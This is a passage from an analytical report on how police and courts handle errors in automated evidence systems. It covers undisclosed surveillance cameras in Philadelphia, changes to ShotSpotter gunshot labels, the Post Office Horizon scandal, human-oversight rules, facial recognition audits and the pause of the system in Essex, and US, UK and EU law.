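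Philadelphia narcotics officers left another technology, the city's surveillance cameras, out of their paperwork. In 2019 an officer reported watching a drug sale from an unmarked car. Paula Sen, a public defender, subpoenaed footage from nearby city cameras on a hunch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly narcotics cops secretly used surveillance cameras* reports that she received more than an hour of video in which police had zoomed and panned to follow her client, and that it showed no crime. Sen and a colleague later reviewed 37 of the squad's cases from two months of 2023 and found that officers had used the cameras in 86 per cent of their arrests without disclosing it.

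In these cases the equipment was accurate but the officers' accounts were false, so the missing records hid officers' errors or lies. Prosecutors have dropped at least 70 cases involving one member of the squad, who told a judge that officers do not note the use of a camera in their paperwork.

Even a suspicious lawyer has little time to obtain the records. Philadelphia deletes the video after 30 days and the log of who controlled each camera after 90, while a drug case takes about a year. Deleting footage protects the privacy of everyone else on the street, but a defendant who learns of the camera at trial will usually be too late to get it. The evidence also achieved little when Sen gave it to the police. Internal Affairs concluded that the officer in the 2019 case had merely failed to investigate thoroughly, a minor offence.

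### Gunshots found on a second listening

Sometimes a company changes a system's output after police contact it, and the two sides in court disagree about whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. On 1 April 2016 a police officer in Rochester, New York, fired four times at Silvon Simmons and hit him three times. The officer said Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter's software had labelled the sounds as a helicopter and sent no alert. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York's *Simmons v. Ferrigno, II et al* (2023) describes what followed. Police asked the company to listen to a longer recording for more shots. An employee changed the label to "Multiple Gunshots", with the note "per customer", raised the count from three to four, and then found another sound two seconds earlier. A fifth shot would support the officer's account, since he had fired only four.

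A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun. The trial judge threw out the conviction, ruling that the jury should not have heard the ShotSpotter evidence, and prosecutors could not continue without it. Simmons sued the officers and the company, accusing them of fabricating the fifth shot. The federal court found no evidence of fabrication and ruled for ShotSpotter, noting that police had not told its employee how many shots to look for. The claims against the officers went to trial, where jurors could hear the recordings but the judge did not let ShotSpotter's staff give an opinion that the noises were gunshots. The jury found for the officers in 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025).

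VICE's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021) alleged that such changes were frequent. Its other main example was Michael Williams, whom Chicago police accused of shooting a passenger in his car in May 2020. The software had labelled the sound a firework, and a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. VICE also reported that the company had later moved the location by a mile, but corrected this after court documents showed that the coordinates had always pointed to the same junction and only the street address had changed.

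ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) points out that the reviewer changed the label within a minute of the sound, months before Williams became a suspect. The company is right that this was routine review rather than a favour to police. Williams still spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence (Insurance Journal, 2022). After Chicago settled his lawsuit in March 2026, SoundThinking (2026) said that it had warned prosecutors that its sensors are not designed to detect a shot inside a closed car, and that the arrest report never mentioned ShotSpotter. That omission may mean the alert played no part in the arrest, but police reports often leave out the technology behind an arrest, as in the Miami cases.

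The accusation of fabrication has therefore failed, but the Rochester case shows a weakness in how the company learns of errors. Everyone agrees that the police fired four shots, so the helicopter label was wrong. The error came to light because the police knew there had been gunfire and wanted the recording. Police have much less reason to ask the company to listen again when an alert supports their case. The employee also knew that an officer was involved and that police wanted more shots found. People who compare faces accept a weaker resemblance after being told that two pictures match, and someone listening for gunshots may be influenced in the same way.

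### The Post Office and its computer

In Britain the best-known failure to admit errors in computer records involved the Post Office rather than the police. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon often recorded a cash shortfall at a branch, and the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

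Many sub-postmasters reported unexplained shortfalls to a helpline, and many recall being told that nobody else had the problem. Each could see only one branch's accounts, so a fault affecting many branches looked to them like their own mistake, or to investigators like theft. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu, which kept a log of known errors, held that evidence. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had not disclosed bugs he knew about. Most people already convicted learned of that advice only years later.

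More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

Like the sub-postmasters, defendants who never learn of a face search see only their own case and cannot tell whether the system has failed before. But the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it collected money from the people it accused, whereas police forces rarely gain financially from a false match and usually need a separate prosecutor. No court has found that a police force defended an alert system for years while its lawyers knew the evidence was unsafe.

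The biggest difference between Horizon and police alerts is that in most Horizon cases the shortfall on the screen was the only sign of a crime, so a sub-postmaster had no real thief to point to and no alibi to offer. A face match usually follows a real crime, and bank records or a work calendar can clear the wrong suspect even if police never admit that the software was wrong. Gunshot evidence can be closer to Horizon. In Rochester, witnesses disagreed about whether there had been a fifth shot, and Simmons had no alibi because he was known to have been at the scene.

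## Which safeguards change what officers do

Police forces and governments usually promise that a person will check an automated output before anyone acts on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that such promises can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials may disagree with the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

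### Does a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Green cites evidence that people overseeing algorithms accept wrong advice, reject good advice, and improve only a little with training. A rule requiring human oversight therefore leaves many errors in place, Green argues, but it reassures politicians and the public, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to improve or abandon. The rule also lets the agency's leaders and the supplier blame whoever was using the system. After Robert Williams's arrest, all three companies behind Detroit's face recognition system blamed its operators, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green replies that police leaders and the companies had chosen to use, in a largely black city, software known to be less accurate with black faces.

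Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to publish evidence, under one proposal, that it suits the decision and that their staff can catch its errors in tests. The public or an accountable body would then have to approve the algorithm.

The main weakness in this argument is that poor oversight can still be better than none. Much of Green's evidence concerns judges and volunteers who could change a prediction in either direction and often made it worse. A police reviewer who can only reject matches cannot create a false one, and officers in the London trials rejected 16 of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray analysed. Green's claim that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own may be true for comparing two similar faces, but an officer can check a licence plate against a screen in seconds, and a detective can ask a suspect's employer whether the suspect was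 at work.

Green's point about false reassurance holds despite this objection. The Home Office defended the biased search software in the national police database by citing human checks that the laboratory had not tested. But Green offers examples rather than a comparison, so he cannot show that agencies would have dropped such software without a promise of oversight. Public approval does not guarantee better results either. Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, a mostly elected civilian body, approved rules for face recognition in September 2019, but police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

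### Rules against arresting on a match alone

Many American police departments forbid arrests based only on a face match. The rule is weak on its own, because detectives can satisfy its wording by running a line-up, and the Washington Post found that many broke it.

Detroit accepted stricter rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its detectives may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they can hold a line-up. Officers must also be trained on the software's risks. The city agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used a match to obtain an arrest warrant, and to tell prosecutors about any arrest made without independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so senior officers can't quietly stop applying it during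 that time.

The earlier example of 100 suspects found by face searches, 20 of them guilty, gives a rough estimate of the effect of requiring other evidence before a line-up. With a line-up alone, witnesses picked 12 guilty suspects and 32 innocent ones. Suppose detectives first had to find phone records placing the suspect near the scene, and such records existed for 80 per cent of the guilty and 2 per cent of the innocent. Witnesses would then pick about ten guilty suspects and at most one innocent one. Police would make two or three fewer correct arrests and more than 30 fewer wrongful ones, but they would have to spend time obtaining records for every suspect.

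There is little evidence that Detroit's detectives comply. The review of past cases can show how often they used to skip independent evidence, but not whether they still do. The city's three known wrongful arrests after face searches all came before the settlement. But even if such arrests had continued at the rate of the five and a half years before it, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing none since, and new cases can take years to emerge.

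Police have also evaded stricter limits. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, had got around a city ban on facial recognition by asking a neighbouring force to run searches. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for two years, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. Both cities had clear rules, but nobody outside the police checked whether officers followed them.

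### What reviewers are allowed to see

Forces can change what reviewers know when they compare faces. Hiding similarity scores is very easy but probably does little, since scores in the experiments changed how alike two faces seemed without measurably changing whom people picked. There is better evidence for hiding criminal records. Shuffling the candidates removes the advantage of being first on the list, but it slows reviewers down because they can no longer start with the most likely face. Hurried fingerprint examiners missed more true matches lower down the list. Green also cites experiments in which people made better decisions if they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing the algorithm's.

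Reviewers who know a colleague's conclusion may confirm it even when it is wrong. In 2004, after the Madrid train bombings, the FBI's fingerprint software returned Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as one of 20 candidates for a print found on a bag of detonators. An examiner declared a match, and colleagues who knew his conclusion confirmed it. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the FBI accepted that Spanish police had matched the print to another man. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some cases, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first decided.

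The Maryland face-comparison experiment allows a rough estimate of the benefit. The table again assumes 100 searches, with the culprit as the top candidate in 40 and an innocent person in the other 60.

| Who reviews the match | Culprits accepted | Innocent people accepted | Share of accepted matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, told the software found a match | 29 | 15 | 34% |
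| One person, told nothing | 28 | 11 | 29% |
| Two people, the second told that the first accepted | 20 | 3 | 12% |
| Two people, both told nothing | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A second reviewer removes most of the remaining errors but also rejects about eight more culprits. Hiding the first reviewer's result from the second helps only slightly in these figures, but costs nothing extra. The table overstates how well both pairs of reviewers perform, because it assumes that a face that fools one reviewer is no more likely than any other to fool the next. Close look-alikes fool many people, so a real second reviewer would catch fewer errors.

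### Thresholds and training

A higher threshold works even if officers' beliefs and habits don't change, because officers never receive the weaker alerts. It also misses more suspects. The Met's present threshold would have prevented many of the wrong stops in its early trials, but it would also have missed most of the wanted people whom officers found.

Essex Police asked the police's chief scientific adviser, Professor Paul Taylor (not the criminologist who studied dispatch warnings), where to set its threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that he advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 per cent and false alarms by 0.23 per cent, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. If both figures are percentage points, a crowd of 20,000 that included 13 people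 on the watchlist would produce about 46 more false alerts at the lower setting. Officers would find one more wanted person in every four or five such crowds, so they would handle roughly 200 extra false alerts for each extra person found.

Training is cheaper and more popular. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports research in which 35 per cent of people named proper officer training as a top factor in regulating police face recognition, second only to accuracy. But studies cited by Green found that automation bias persisted after training, even when people were explicitly told to verify the output. Training probably helps most where officers lack a basic fact, as in Reno, where Richard Jager had received no training and treated a casino's "100% match" as proof of identity. It helps less where officers already doubt an alert but expect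 trouble for ignoring it.

### Disclosure, logs and protected reports

Telling defendants about a face search lets them look for errors, which they have a strong reason to do. It could also make detectives more careful, since they would expect a defence lawyer to ask what other evidence they had. No study seems to have compared detectives' work in places with and without a duty to disclose. The benefit also often comes late, because a lawyer usually receives the information after the arrest. A duty to disclose can weaken prosecutions. Francisco Arteaga's charges were reduced after police refused to disclose details of their search, which was a loss to justice if he was guilty but gave him some protection if he was innocent.

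A log of every alert and its outcome would let managers see mistakes that now go unrecorded. At one minute per plate, Los Angeles officers would need about 99 hours in total to record what happened after each of the 5,911 plates that set off alerts in the city's two-month audit. But a log changes nothing unless someone reads it and can act on it. At Avon and Somerset Police, for example, thousands of performance scores went unused.

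After three false alerts in a short period, Essex Police traced the errors to poor watchlist pictures and changed its software to reject any face smaller than 100 pixels (Essex Police, 2026). The same procedure bars officers from loading a watchlist more than 24 hours before a deployment begins, which reduces the risk of stopping someone police no longer want. These rules add some work and keep wanted people off the watchlist if their only photographs are poor.

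Protected reporting would help with errors that staff notice but keep to themselves. The best-known model is in American aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. American police have a similar scheme, LEO Near Miss, but it covers incidents that nearly injured an officer, not false alerts. Extending it would be cheap, although some careless officers would escape discipline. Managers would also not have to act on the reports, and voluntary reports cannot establish an error rate.

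### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Warnings seem to achieve little, so awareness is a modest goal, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

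The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that each person must make their own judgement, but the Act does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer.

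The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, so a country could exempt its police, who are among the main users. Another provision, which has no such exception, says police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a retrospective search. This resembles the American bans on arrests based on a match alone, and has the same gap if a line-up counts as additional evidence.

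These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, according to Biometric Update. It is therefore too early to tell from police experience whether the two-person rule works. The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025. They largely prohibit police from using it in public places, with exceptions such as searches for kidnap victims and for suspects in certain serious crimes (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

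### What Britain's data regulator checked

Britain has relied more on inspection. The ICO began by auditing two Welsh forces, and its *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave their live and retrospective systems the top rating, "high" assurance. Auditors rated 80 per cent of what they examined as high for the live system, which only South Wales Police had adopted, and 64 per cent for the retrospective one. They made six recommendations about live use and 11 about retrospective use.

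The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. They mainly wanted improvements in how long forces keep data and whether documents are up to date. These changes matter for privacy, but a force could make them while its reviewers still accepted a quarter of all wrong matches. The audit also found that the Welsh forces assess every retrospective search afterwards and report the statistics to oversight meetings, a practice that bears directly on errors. The regulator stressed that its findings do "not give the green light to all police forces" (ICO (2025)).

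An earlier, broader audit reached a harsher conclusion. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from MCTD, a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, examined three trials of facial recognition, two in South Wales and one in London. All three failed its minimum ethical and legal standards. South Wales Police may have improved since those trials, but the two audits also used different tests, so the later rating does not refute the earlier finding.

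The ICO published its overall findings in August 2026. It had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training and records, and checks on accuracy and bias. Only 17 of the 107 came from the joint Welsh audit. In November 2026 the ICO made another 29 recommendations to the Metropolitan Police.

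Muncaster reports that forces generally complied better when using facial recognition live than retrospectively. One likely reason is that live cameras operate in public, campaigners count the vans and courts have examined the rules, whereas detectives run retrospective searches at a desk. Leicestershire Police began trialling retrospective searches in 2015. More than ten years later, the ICO still had to tell the force to cover its searches of the national database in its facial recognition policy, according to Biometric Update. Essex was an exception, rated high for retrospective use and only "reasonable" for live.

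The difference is worrying because most of the known wrongful arrests in Britain and the United States began with a retrospective search.

### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024 and later commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system. In the test, 188 actors walked past its cameras in Chelmsford. The system was significantly more likely to recognise black people on the watchlist than people of other ethnicities, and more likely to recognise men than women. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said a black offender who passed the cameras therefore had a greater chance of being identified (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

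The force stopped deploying the system after 26 August 2025. It asked the supplier to improve the software, examined the results of past deployments, and consulted its ethics committee and Taylor. In a second test, by the National Physical Laboratory, the system recognised 94 per cent of black men and 86 per cent of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. By March 2026 the force said it was ready to deploy the system again.

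Essex Police credits the system with more than 120 arrests, or roughly ten for each month of use before the pause. At that rate, the pause of almost seven months may have meant some 70 fewer arrests, although officers may have caught some of those people in other ways.

The pause was possible partly because researchers had run a test in which they knew everyone's identity. Ordinary deployments would not have revealed the problem, because police don't know which wanted people have walked past unrecognised. The force's own records looked excellent, with only one incorrect alert.

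Essex also cites its equality duty and "relevant case law" as reasons for testing. The duty requires public bodies in Britain to consider whether their policies discriminate, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its software for bias. Campaigners added pressure in May 2025, when Big Brother Watch revealed that Essex's equality assessment relied on tests of different software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. But the Cambridge research had started that January, so the criticism cannot have prompted it.

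Essex also controlled its own system. Its chief constable could stop using a few vans without asking other forces to give anything up, unlike the national police chiefs who had tried to raise the threshold for the shared database.

Outside advice may have helped too. Essex Police (2026) records that the force consulted its ethics committee in July 2023, more than a year before the first deployment, whereas the ethics group at Avon and Somerset had never met. The committee later told Essex not to favour one of the two studies over the other.

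The correction was far from complete. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. By then the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Essex also settled on a threshold of 55, the setting at which the Cambridge researchers had found the disparity. The supplier says it has reduced the disparity. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference, but this is weak reassurance because a real difference may still exist.

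The force's account of false alerts is harder to defend. It says neither study found evidence that the system disproportionately misidentifies people, but four of the six people the system wrongly identified in the Cambridge test were black, although black people made up a quarter of the sample. At least four of the six would be black by chance about one time in 27, and the Cambridge report described chance alone as an unlikely explanation. Six errors are too few to settle the matter, which is a reason for more testing.

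### The state of the law

England and Wales have no statute specifically for police facial recognition. When the Home Office opened a ten-week consultation in December 2025, it conceded that the existing rules were a "patchwork". To understand them, an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation and police guidance. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to 50.

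The ICO told the government that more specific legal requirements could make police use more consistent, if they added to data protection law rather than replacing it. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends an Act of Parliament for the general rules and main safeguards, with detailed regulations that ministers could update more easily. The Home Office announced stronger laws in November 2026, but police expanded their use of the cameras before Parliament set the new limits.

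The United States has no federal law on police face recognition. About 15 states had some limit on it by the start of 2025, though the details vary widely. Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions, and Green criticises this kind of phrase as undefined. But the law also forbids police to treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and requires them to tell defendants before trial about a face recognition search.

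Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, restricts facial recognition searches mainly to serious crimes and requires additional, independently obtained evidence to establish probable cause. Prosecutors must disclose which systems and databases police searched. If courts read "independently obtained" strictly, a line-up in which a witness merely picks the software's look-alike might not count as additional evidence. Otherwise, Maryland detectives will still be able to rely on such line-ups, which Detroit has banned.

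Virginia takes a similar approach to licence-plate readers. Since July 2025, an alert alone has not been enough to justify a stop. The officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle matches the information in the database. That check would catch misreads like the one behind Denise Green's stop in San Francisco, but not out-of-date records.
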